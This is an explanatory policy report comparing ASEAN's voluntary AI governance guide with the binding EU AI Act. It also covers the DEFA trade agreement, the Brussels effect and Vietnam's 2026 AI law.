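# ASEAN's voluntary approach to AI governance, compared with the EU AI Act and under EU, US and Chinese influence

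## How ASEAN's guidance differs from the EU's law

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (the ASEAN Guide) in February 2024. It is a set of recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI) that companies and governments may follow or ignore. Lawyers call this kind of text soft law, meaning guidance, principles or codes that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The European Union (EU) instead has a binding regulation, the AI Act, in force since August 2024, which bans some uses of AI, attaches duties to others and backs both with fines.

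ASEAN, founded in 1967, had ten members when it issued the Guide: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam (Aw, Warren and McClymont, *ASEAN Publishes Multipurpose AI Governance Guide*). Timor-Leste became the eleventh in October 2025. ASEAN has a secretariat in Jakarta but no legislature to pass regional laws. Its members decide by consensus and stay out of one another's domestic affairs, a practice diplomats call the ASEAN Way. To make a binding rule, they must sign a treaty, as they did for digital trade in November 2026 with the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). An EU regulation, by contrast, applies directly in all 27 member states as soon as it takes effect. ASEAN's AI policy is therefore separate from AI law in Southeast Asia, where each of the eleven governments may legislate as it likes and some already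 have.

### The ASEAN Guide

ASEAN (2024) wrote the Guide mainly for organisations that build or use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict, classify or recommend, in commercial and non-military settings. Two chapters contain advice for governments on training workers, funding research and setting up a regional working group. ASEAN consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's voluntary ethics guidelines of 2019, and it adapted the questionnaire at the back from one published by Singapore's data protection commission. In a bulletin for companies, ASEAN (2024) called the Guide "business-friendly".

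Seven principles come first:

- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when AI is involved in a decision and be able to follow its reasons.
- **Fairness and equity:** companies should test for bias and correct it.
- **Security and safety:** systems should withstand attack, and people should be able to intervene before a system does harm.
- **Human-centricity:** AI should benefit people, which rules out design tricks that steer users against their own interests.
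- **Privacy and data governance:** companies should handle data lawfully and collect no more than they need.
- **Accountability and integrity:** the organisation using a system answers for its decisions.
- **Robustness and reliability:** systems should cope with errors and unfamiliar input.

ASEAN then turns these into advice on four areas of company practice. Internal governance means clear roles and, for firms that can afford it, an ethics board. Operations management covers a system from data collection through testing to monitoring after release. Communication with stakeholders includes telling customers about the AI and giving them a way to complain. The guidance sets out its most detailed method for the fourth area, human involvement in decisions, which is also the closest to the EU's law.

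The company first estimates how likely its system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, considering effects on livelihoods, privacy and the integrity of markets, and whether the harm is reversible. It then uses the estimate to choose one of three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor makes the diagnosis after seeing a prediction. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts alone, as when software suggests products on a shopping site. ASEAN advises a human in the loop where severity and probability are both high, and accepts minimal human intervention where both are low.

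ASEAN's guidance names three levels of risk, but its definitions leave no cases for the medium level. It sorts systems by high or low severity and high or low probability, which gives four combinations. High risk covers any system with high severity "and/or" high probability, which accounts for three of the combinations, and minimal risk covers the fourth. A company can work with this gap because ASEAN already leaves the definition of harm to context and expects it to vary by sector, but the same gap would be a problem in a statute, where a company has to know which duties apply to it.

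The Guide states that adoption is voluntary and that nothing in it changes anyone's obligations under national law. A company that fills in the questionnaire keeps the answers for its own files.

ASEAN (2025) published an extension on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. It keeps the seven principles, and the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia describes it as a resource for policymakers. Its chapter on risks has a section on frontier and systemic risks, whose heading marks them "for Future Consideration". The extension is also soft law, as is the Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which adds suggested steps for member governments.

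### The AI Act

The EU's legislators sorted uses of AI into categories in advance. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring and manipulation likely to cause significant harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, added two more: systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that markets such a system breaks the ban if it built the system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has no reasonable safeguards in place.

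A system counts as high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already requires outside inspection under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The second is when it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring or border control. The provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, has the heaviest duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data that meets quality criteria, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and check that it meets these requirements before sale. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

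The tier below these carries transparency duties. Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that these duties cover chatbots, which people might mistake for a human, and systems that generate synthetic content, whose output must be marked as artificial. All other systems are minimal-risk. The Act imposes almost no duties on them and encourages voluntary codes of conduct, so the EU also has some soft law in its lowest tier.

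The Act covers general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, in a separate chapter, outside its risk levels. Providers must document these models. Those with the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. Most of these providers have signed a code of practice for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026). The EU already regulates the risks that ASEAN's extension leaves for later.

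Member states and the Commission share enforcement. Every member state had to name its authorities, including a market surveillance authority to police AI systems, by 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 national contact points in March 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the July amendments, it is also the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection.

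*The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A group with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million for breaching its duties on high-risk AI systems, while a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000.

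Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the text of the Act with the July changes marked.

The duties for high-risk AI systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), the existing bans, the duties for general-purpose models and most transparency duties kept their dates. The timetable as of December 2026 is as follows.

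| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; the Commission's power to enforce the duties of the most advanced models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
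| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products under Annex I |

The core of the EU AI Act, which other governments are most often urged to copy, is still at least a year from taking effect.

### Risk as advice and risk as law

Both instruments are risk-based. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which are also the two axes of ASEAN's risk matrix. The instruments differ in who assesses the risk and what follows from the assessment. Under ASEAN's guidance, a company assesses its own system and chooses its own safeguards, so two banks could grade identical software differently without breaking any ASEAN rule. The EU uses risk-tiered regulation, in which legislators have assessed whole classes of use, recorded the results in the Act's annexes and attached duties and penalties to each class. A provider can sometimes argue that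 its Annex III system poses no significant risk, but never when the system profiles individual people.

The AI Act is binding and the ASEAN Guide is voluntary, but the Guide is as general as the Act. Writers on the subject tend to combine the difference in legal force with a less accurate contrast between one EU law for all sectors and a sector-by-sector approach in ASEAN. The Guide's worked cases come from a ride-hailing and payments company, a firm that predicts hospital bills, a Philippine conglomerate and Singapore's education ministry, among others. Where Southeast Asia does regulate by sector, national ministries and supervisors are responsible. The EU's law is not uniform across sectors either. The July amendments moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, so the requirements for it will come through the EU's separate law on machines.

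ASEAN's guidance is voluntary, but on paper it sometimes demands more than the AI Act. Under the guidance, even minimal-risk systems should meet "information and transparency obligations", and companies should estimate energy use and redesign jobs that AI changes. The AI Act's duties are binding but can be mild. Since July 2026, for example, companies have only had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, with no particular level to reach.

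### One loan-scoring system, two banks

Suppose a company in Singapore sells two banks, one in Southeast Asia and one in Germany, software that scores loan applicants.

ASEAN lists predicting creditworthiness among the uses of AI that could entrench discrimination if not properly managed. Under its guidance, the Southeast Asian bank should estimate how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Because a wrongful refusal can deprive someone of a home or a business, the bank would probably choose to keep a human in the loop, with a loan officer making the decision and using the score as one input. It should also test the system on different demographic groups, offer refused applicants a review by a person and explain the refusal in terms they can use. ASEAN gives the example of telling an applicant that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15 per cent lower.

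Most of this advice is for the bank. ASEAN holds the deployer accountable and suggests that it use its contract with the developer to obtain what it needs, such as the sources of the data and the safeguards in the model. If the bank does so, the Singapore company is bound by that contract, but only to the bank.

ASEAN does not check whether companies follow the Guide. The working group that the Guide proposes would share tools and advice but would have no power to inspect anyone. If the company and the bank both do nothing, neither faces any consequence under the Guide. They may well face consequences under local law, since data protection statutes, banking rules and any national AI law still apply.

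In Germany the law classifies the system as high-risk, so the company has no estimate to make. Scoring the creditworthiness of individuals is on the Annex III list (scoring firms is not), and because the system involves profiling, the company cannot claim an exemption. Once the high-risk duties apply, the company must meet all the requirements for providers, appoint a representative in the EU, register the system and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. These duties would apply even if the company hosted the software in Singapore and sent only the scores to Germany, because the bank would still be using the output in the EU. The bank must assign people to oversee the system, tell applicants about it and, as Smuha points out, assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

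The Singapore company can carry out the first check of its loan software itself, much as it might with ASEAN's questionnaire, because within Annex III only biometric systems can require an outside certifier. But under the Act, the company must sign a declaration that the system conforms, and a German authority can demand the supporting documents. For the bank's use of the system, that authority is normally the bank's supervisor. A company that ignores these requirements risks an order to take the product off the market and a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

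Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, as amended, a high-risk system already on the EU market before the high-risk requirements take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit exempts every unit of the same model. If the company sells a single copy to the German bank in November 2027, it can keep selling that version across the EU without meeting the requirements.

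## Why ASEAN chose voluntary guidance

### The record of 2023

In July 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Reuters' *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries* described a European campaign to persuade Asian governments to follow it. The EU and its member states had sent officials for talks with at least ten countries. Reuters named five, two of which, Singapore and the Philippines, belong to ASEAN. The Europeans wanted technology firms to face rules like those in the draft Act, including requirements to disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content.

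Much of this account comes from people Reuters did not name. Senior officials from both continents described the talks, and seven people close to the talks described the lukewarm response. Two European politicians spoke openly: Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, who was in South Korea and Japan to discuss AI and chips, and Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, who confirmed similar talks with Canada, Turkey and Israel. They were lobbying individual governments, and Reuters did not report a formal request to ASEAN as a body.

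In October, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* revealed the contents of ASEAN's confidential draft guidance. Its account of the draft is firmer than its account of the talks, because the reporters had read the draft themselves. The draft had no category of unacceptable risk, and so no counterpart to the AI Act's bans. It also asked companies to take cultural differences between countries into account. Three unnamed sources said that the draft was going to technology companies for comment. Meta, IBM and Google had received it.

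Reuters called the draft a setback for the EU's push for globally harmonised rules. European officials publicly differed on whether they wanted such rules. In late June van Huffelen hoped EU regulation would be "copied, applicable and mirrored" abroad, as the EU's data protection law had been. In October a Commission spokesperson said the EU was "not seeking full harmonisation" and cared about similar principles. Van Huffelen spoke for one member state and the spokesperson for the Commission, which had proposed the Act, so the two officials may have been describing different policies. By October, though, van Huffelen was also speaking only of agreement on basic principles of human rights. ASEAN had little trouble with this smaller request because it had already used the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines as a reference.

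ASEAN had chosen to write a guide before the press reported any of this. Its digital ministers met in Boracay, Philippines, on 9 and 10 February 2023 and welcomed plans to write a regional guide to AI governance and ethics that year. Their joint statement, published by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI's *The 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting and Related Meetings at the Philippines* (2023)), does not use the word "voluntary", but guides are not binding in ASEAN's practice. By June, Singapore was leading the drafting and officials hoped to finish by the end of the year, according to Potkin and Wongcha-um's *Southeast Asia to set ‘guardrails’ on AI with new governance code*. The European Parliament did not adopt its negotiating position on the AI Act until that month.

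Grace Yuehan Wang, a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, dates the European tour to "early 2023" (Wang, in *ASEAN’s Approach to AI Governance*), so some of the talks may have come before the Boracay meeting. The ministers could also have known the outline of the EU's law, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. But there is no sign that they ever considered a binding regional law on AI, so it is misleading to say that ASEAN rejected the EU's model. European lobbying could still have affected the content of the Guide. For instance, voluntary guidance can advise companies never to build a social scoring system, but ASEAN's draft named no uses that companies should avoid entirely.

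### ASEAN has no legislature

The simplest explanation is that ASEAN could not have passed an AI Act even if it had wanted one. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, cites ASEAN's lack of a parliament as an obstacle to binding regional laws (2025, in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*).

ASEAN's members can still sign treaties, and they were negotiating one, DEFA, when they endorsed the Guide. Negotiations opened in September 2023, five months before the endorsement, and ministers signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) calls it ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on digital trade, cross-border data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It replaces a 2019 agreement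 on electronic commerce.

AI had a modest place in the DEFA talks from the start. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), the mandate for the talks, put it under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to set up mechanisms for governments to cooperate on standards and regulations as technology changed. Such a commitment obliges governments to work together but places no duties on companies that make AI systems, such as loan-scoring tools.

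Descriptions of the finished agreement are consistent with the mandate. *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2026), by the British industry association techUK, lists AI among the emerging technologies the agreement covers. Singapore's trade ministry, quoted by Bernama in May 2026, said that DEFA "breaks new ground" by addressing AI, financial technology and the protection of source code. Neither description mentions banned uses of AI, risk categories or fines. How much the AI provisions require of governments depends on their exact wording, which these summaries do not quote.

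DEFA is firmer on trade. It bans import duties on cross-border digital transmissions, according to techUK's summary as published by Wired-GOV. Its protection of source code may matter more for AI. The equivalent clause in the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that includes several ASEAN members, stops governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software, with some exceptions. If DEFA's clause works the same way, the agreement's strictest rule on AI will limit regulators more than companies.

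Even under a binding agreement, members need not all take on the same commitments at the same time. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told Cepeda that countries that are ready may go ahead with particular initiatives while others join later. For example, he said, a group of members could open up data flows in one sector, with safeguards for privacy and national security. DEFA is due to enter into force 180 days after signature, which would be 13 May 2027. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March 2026 that the text would also need domestic approval in the member states, including ratification in the Philippines. The agreement may therefore take effect on different dates in different countries.

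ASEAN's lack of a legislature cannot by itself explain its choice of soft law. Its governments were negotiating a treaty, DEFA, with AI in the mandate for the talks, and they used it for cooperation. Speed is a better argument. The Guide took a year from the ministers' statement to publication, while DEFA took more than three years from the opening of talks to signature. But the EU's AI Act also took just over three years from proposal to entry into force.

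### The members differ too much

ASEAN members' rules on censorship, misinformation and hate speech vary widely, and Reuters gave these as the main example of how far their laws diverge. Thailand, for instance, has laws against criticising its monarchy. A regional rule on chatbot output would have to fit all of these laws.

They differ as much in what their governments can do. Trajano found in September 2025 that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos had no dedicated national AI strategy or agency, while Singapore had published its first strategy in 2019 and a toolkit for testing AI systems in 2022. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* also describes readiness across the region as uneven. A law that requires inspectors would have little effect in countries without them.

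Their priorities also differ. *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* (Keith, 2024) compared national AI policies through close reading and topic modelling, a statistical method that finds recurring themes in text. The policies of Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam gave most weight to developing people's skills, while those of Singapore and Australia gave most weight to ethics. Keith still judged the policies largely compatible and found their ethical content broadly similar.

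That finding supports a good objection. Disagreement about speech is a reason to leave speech out of a regional law, but it has little bearing on software that scores loans or reads X-rays. A regional law could also give states with less capacity more time, as DEFA does. The EU faced a similar problem when it passed one law for 27 countries, many of which were late in preparing their authorities.

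In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then Speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said at Davos that his country would present a legal framework for AI to ASEAN when it took the chair in 2026. The framework would be based on the Philippines' own draft legislation (Reuters' *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says*). ASEAN published a voluntary guide a few weeks later. Wang traces the proposal to the Philippines' outsourcing industry, which runs call centres and similar services for foreign firms. The industry made up 7.5 per cent of the economy, and by one estimate generative AI put roughly 1.6 million workers at risk.

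By the end of 2025 the plan looked doubtful. RSIS's *Regional and Domestic Interests in the Philippines’ ASEAN Agenda* (2025) gave two reasons: DEFA had shown that such an agreement could take years, and the Philippines had a less comprehensive AI framework than some of the neighbours it would have to persuade. The commentary suggested guidance for single sectors, such as health care and finance, instead of a second binding digital agreement. Romualdez was also no longer Speaker by January 2026.

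There is no public sign that the Philippines ever proposed a legal framework for AI to the other ASEAN members. Its main economic project on AI during its year as chair was a leaders' declaration, with an action plan, on helping small businesses grow by using AI, according to slides that Development Asia (2026) published in May. In October President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. called AI "the elephant in the room" and looked to DEFA, and to Singapore as the next chair, to carry the work forward (Cepeda (2026), in *Philippine President Marcos looks to Singapore to build on ASEAN digital pact*). He spoke about safeguards and retraining workers but did not mention a legal framework.

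This is weak evidence that ASEAN's members are too different to agree, because the country that made the promise appears to have dropped it and had its own reasons to do so. The evidence would be strong if the other members had debated a proposal and refused it.

### Regulating before the harms are clear

Officials most often explained the choice by saying that it was too early to regulate AI, though they nearly always spoke anonymously. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters in October 2023 that the EU had regulated too quickly, before anyone fully understood AI's harms and benefits. "We still want innovation," one of them said. Officials from Singapore and the Philippines had made much the same point in July.

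According to RSIS's *How ASEAN Can Contribute to International AI Governance Frameworks*, Singapore's government thought it had much to learn before deciding on regulation, and built tools for testing AI models in the meantime. Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in *AI rules needed in ASEAN, experts say* (Sarmiento, 2023) that the region's governments saw AI through a "pragmatic, utilitarian lens", as a way to boost the economy and improve public services. ASEAN's digital masterplan (ASEAN, 2021) already reflected that outlook before the argument over the AI Act, asking governments to work towards removing unneeded regulatory barriers.

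Waiting to regulate AI was harder to justify for harms that were already foreseeable. ASEAN's own draft warned of deepfakes, impersonation and misinformation, but left the response to each country. Trajano notes that people have since used deepfakes in election campaigns, and that the Philippines responded with binding rules on AI in campaigning. Even without knowing how AI would develop, people could foresee that a fake video of a candidate could mislead voters. Uncertainty is a better argument for delay where the technology is new, as with the most advanced models, or where a law would have to list risky uses years in advance.

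The EU has since postponed its high-risk duties, which gives the officials some support because it suggests that the EU legislated before it could carry out its own law. The delay does not show that the law was aimed at the wrong harms, or that it would have slowed innovation in Southeast Asia. The officials whom Reuters quoted predicted such a slowdown but gave no figures.

### What companies wanted

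Technology executives told Reuters that they liked ASEAN's approach because it limited compliance costs in a region where local laws were already complex. Stephen Braim, IBM's vice president of government affairs in Asia and the only executive quoted by name, was pleased that the draft "aligns closely with other leading AI frameworks", such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's framework is also voluntary, and a company that already followed it could reuse much of its work in Southeast Asia.

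American business groups were also pleased with the final text. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* called it light-touch and contrasted ASEAN's "pragmatic" view of AI with a "fear-based" one. Wang notes that no Chinese company is publicly known to have received the draft, although China is ASEAN's largest trading partner.

The evidence does not show that American companies wrote the Guide to suit themselves. The ministers had decided on a guide in February 2023, and companies had the draft in October. Reuters did not report what changes the companies asked for or whether ASEAN made any. European companies wanted much the same thing as American ones. In June 2023, 160 executives signed a letter warning that the AI Act could harm Europe's competitiveness. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals in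 the region, asked for "business-friendly regulations" in DEFA.

A voluntary guide may not be the cheapest option for companies. A firm that sells in all eleven countries still has to follow eleven sets of rules. The number of AI rules will rise as members legislate, and Vietnam has already passed an AI law. One binding regional standard could cost such a firm less than many national ones, a common business argument for EU regulations. Companies that preferred guidance in 2023 were comparing it with a law like the AI Act, when no ASEAN member had an AI law of its own.

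### The case for binding rules

Trajano gives ASEAN's approach some credit for the region's digital growth but thinks the risks now call for more binding regulation. The main worry is people who exploit gaps between legal systems, such as someone who makes fraudulent deepfakes in the country with the weakest rules and targets victims in the others. Voluntary guidance would not stop them, because only companies that already want to behave well will follow it.

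*From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, a January 2026 commentary in Modern Diplomacy, adds that members have taken up ASEAN's guidance unevenly because some lack the money, institutions or skills. It proposes a treaty that would borrow the AI Act's risk categories, phased deadlines and technical assistance. It cites as a precedent ASEAN's 2002 agreement on haze, the smoke from forest and peat fires that drifts across borders. That precedent is discouraging because Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify the agreement until 2014. If important members were as slow to ratify an AI treaty, the gaps it was meant to close would remain. Criminal law and police cooperation may do more against fraud than AI regulation, and the Philippines already applies its cybercrime law to offences involving deepfakes.

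Defenders of soft law reply that weaker states have to build capacity before they can enforce rules, and that common voluntary minimum standards give them something to build on. Juwita (2025), in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks*, reports the view that voluntary recommendations are a useful starting point for alignment. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, from ERIA, a research institute that advises ASEAN, similarly describes the Responsible AI Roadmap as step-by-step guidance fitted to each member's needs and capabilities. Trajano partly agrees, accepting that many members are still catching up and that soft law reflects this.

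The reply is convincing for Laos or Myanmar but less so for Singapore, which has the expertise to regulate and which Trajano would like to see go first. It also assumes that states must choose between building capacity and making commitments, but DEFA lets them do both by allowing better-prepared members to start early.

### Who uses the Guide

Much of the argument for a voluntary minimum standard depends on whether countries use it. When the Guide came out, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggested judging it by how member states worked its principles into their national frameworks. There is a little evidence that they have done so. Brunei has published a national guide under the same title, which Trajano describes as similar in approach. Trajano also writes that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are "closely following" the ASEAN Guide, but names no policy that any of them took from it.

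In March 2024, ASEAN set up the working group on AI governance that the Guide had proposed. ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) widened the group's responsibilities to include supporting senior digital officials on AI "laws, regulations, and standards", among other subjects. The group can therefore discuss legislation, which goes beyond the Guide, but members still decide whether to legislate.

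There is no public evidence that companies have adopted the Guide. The six organisations in its worked cases already had AI governance measures when ASEAN wrote about them, so the cases do not show that the Guide changed anyone's practices. Nobody appears to have surveyed companies in the region about the Guide.

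## Whether EU rules are spreading to Southeast Asia

European officials won little support in Asia in 2023, but EU rules sometimes spread without lobbying. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies apply EU rules outside the EU because one standard is cheaper or simpler than several, and de jure when governments outside the EU write EU-style rules into their own law.

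Bradford expects the effect where five conditions hold. The EU's market must be too large for companies to give up, and the EU must have the regulatory capacity to write and enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must target something that cannot move out of the EU's reach, which is true of consumers but not of investment capital. The product must also be costly to vary by market, or companies will make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

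In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied these conditions to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They tentatively predicted both forms of the effect for parts of the law. They thought companies would probably sell EU-compliant medical devices and some worker management systems outside Europe, but would be less likely to do so with creditworthiness software, because its markets tend to be regional. They also expected other governments, especially those that trade heavily with the EU, to adopt some rules inspired by the Act.

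### What companies have reason to do

The size of the EU's market matters only to companies that sell there or hope to, so a lender in Manila that scores only Filipino borrowers can ignore it.

The EU's regulatory capacity, which Siegmann and Anderljung counted as a strength in 2022, has looked weaker since the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The delay also means that the condition about strictness is less fully met, because no company has to build a product to meet those duties yet.

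The condition about targets holds for exporters, because an exporter's European customers stay in Europe even if the exporter moves its offices. The exporter can still stop selling there, which is more realistic for a start-up in Jakarta than for Google.

Researchers disagree most about whether it is costly to vary AI products between markets. Siegmann and Anderljung argued that a company may have to split its product early in development and maintain two versions, so selling the EU-compliant version everywhere is sometimes cheaper. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, replies that companies can easily adapt AI applications to different markets, as they already do with many smartphone apps. Crum is probably right about loan scoring. A model for Thai borrowers needs Thai data, so it will differ from a model for German borrowers whatever the law requires. The company's procedures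 are more likely to be the same in both countries. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the requirements on risk management and record-keeping were among the most likely to spread, and a company that has set up good testing and logging for one customer has little reason to run a worse system for another.

Much of the apparent Brussels effect on exporters is the AI Act's direct legal reach. When the Singapore company from the earlier example meets the Act's requirements for its German bank client, it is obeying a law that covers it. A de facto effect would begin only if the company gave its Southeast Asian bank client the same safeguards without being legally required to. Counting the Southeast Asian exporters that comply with the Act would therefore overstate the Brussels effect.

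The de facto effect is most plausible for general-purpose models, because a few companies sell much the same models worldwide and the EU's duties for them already apply. If a provider makes a model safer to satisfy the EU, users in Southeast Asia may benefit too. But EU enforcement doesn't cover them, and they may not get the documents that providers give to European regulators. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, suggests that banks and hospitals in the region use the documentation template from the EU's voluntary code when they question suppliers. Crediting the EU with every safety improvement would be hard, since providers also test their models for their own reasons and for other governments.

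### Why data protection may be a poor guide

The best-known case of the Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It influenced data protection laws in Southeast Asia, including Thailand's 2019 law and Indonesia's 2022 law. People who expect the AI Act to spread often reason from this precedent.

Governments had a reason to copy the GDPR that they don't have for the AI Act. Companies can send personal data from the EU more easily to countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate, and Crum notes that other countries wanted to keep data flowing. The AI Act has no adequacy decisions, so even if Thailand passed an identical law, a Thai company would still have to meet all of the EU's requirements before selling a high-risk system in the EU.

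Crum adds that the GDPR drew on long-established ideas about privacy, whereas the risks of AI are much less certain. A few large internet platforms also did much to spread the GDPR's standards, and Crum expects the market for AI applications to be more fragmented. The AI Act is largely procedural and leaves many standards to be set later, which Crum thinks makes it hard to copy.

Governments still have some commercial reason to keep their AI rules similar to the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that incompatible requirements make trade harder, and a company that faces similar rules at home and in Europe can reuse part of its compliance work. This is a weaker incentive than access to data, and it matters most to countries that export AI products.

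### Vietnam's law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI statute in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets out three risk classes. High-risk systems can significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, the public interest, or national security. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. These classes correspond closely to the AI Act's high-risk, transparency and minimal tiers.

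Under Vietnam's law, providers classify their own systems, as companies do under the ASEAN Guide, but they must report a medium- or high-risk classification to the Ministry of Science and Technology before the system goes into use. Officials can then order a new classification. The EU does not require such notice for an ordinary chatbot, so Vietnam's law is stricter on this point.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical files and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The EU AI Act lists the same duties in nearly the same order. Providers must also show that a system meets the requirements before anyone uses it. Some systems need an outside certifier, and providers can assess the rest themselves.

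Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires outside certification, they also need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The EU, by contrast, requires every foreign provider of a high-risk system to appoint a representative. Vietnam's implementing decree of April 2026 left unclear how its rule applies to services supplied from abroad, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

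The two laws differ more in what they treat as high-risk. Vietnam's list, which took effect on 15 August 2026, names 46 systems across six sectors, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Thirty-one are in transport. Seven are in ethnic and religious affairs, including systems that rank applications for policy benefits, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). Employment is not one of the six sectors, although recruitment is one of the main high-risk uses in the EU.

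Credit scoring appears on both lists, but with different limits. The EU's list covers software that scores individual borrowers, even when a loan officer makes the decision, while Vietnam's covers credit-scoring systems that operate without a credit officer's independent approval. If a bank follows ASEAN's advice and keeps a human in the loop, its system could therefore fall outside Vietnam's list but not the EU's.

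Vietnam also copied the AI Act's bans only in part. Like the EU, it forbids AI that harms people through deception or by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It has no specific ban on social scoring, but it adds a ban on false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Vietnam's procedures for high-risk systems are closer to the EU's than its bans are, whereas Crum had thought other countries might well copy the bans and would find the procedures harder to adopt.

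Other parts of Vietnam's law have no equivalent in the AI Act. The deployer of a high-risk system must compensate people for damage even if everyone followed the rules, and may then seek repayment from the provider or developer. Important AI applications in essential sectors, which the prime minister will list, must run on national AI infrastructure. The state will also build computing capacity and Vietnamese language models, set up a development fund and help small companies with the cost of assessments. Unlike the AI Act, the law has no separate duties for general-purpose models and mentions them mainly as something the state should develop.

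Existing systems get a grace period instead of the EU's open-ended exemption. Those in healthcare, education and finance have until 1 September 2027 to comply, and the others have until 1 March 2027.

### Four other national approaches

No other large economy in the region has gone as far as Vietnam. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Country | Main instruments | Latest known status | Relation to the AI Act |
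|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March 2026 | Similar classes and provider duties; different high-risk list and a larger role for the state |
| Thailand | Draft AI act | Still a draft in September 2026 | Combines risk control with state support for AI |
| Malaysia | AI Governance Bill | Due in parliament in early 2027 | Stricter controls for high-risk systems, alongside existing sectoral laws |
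| Indonesia | Two presidential regulations, on an AI roadmap and AI ethics | Awaiting the president's signature in September 2026 | No general AI statute |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and existing statutes | In use | No general AI statute |

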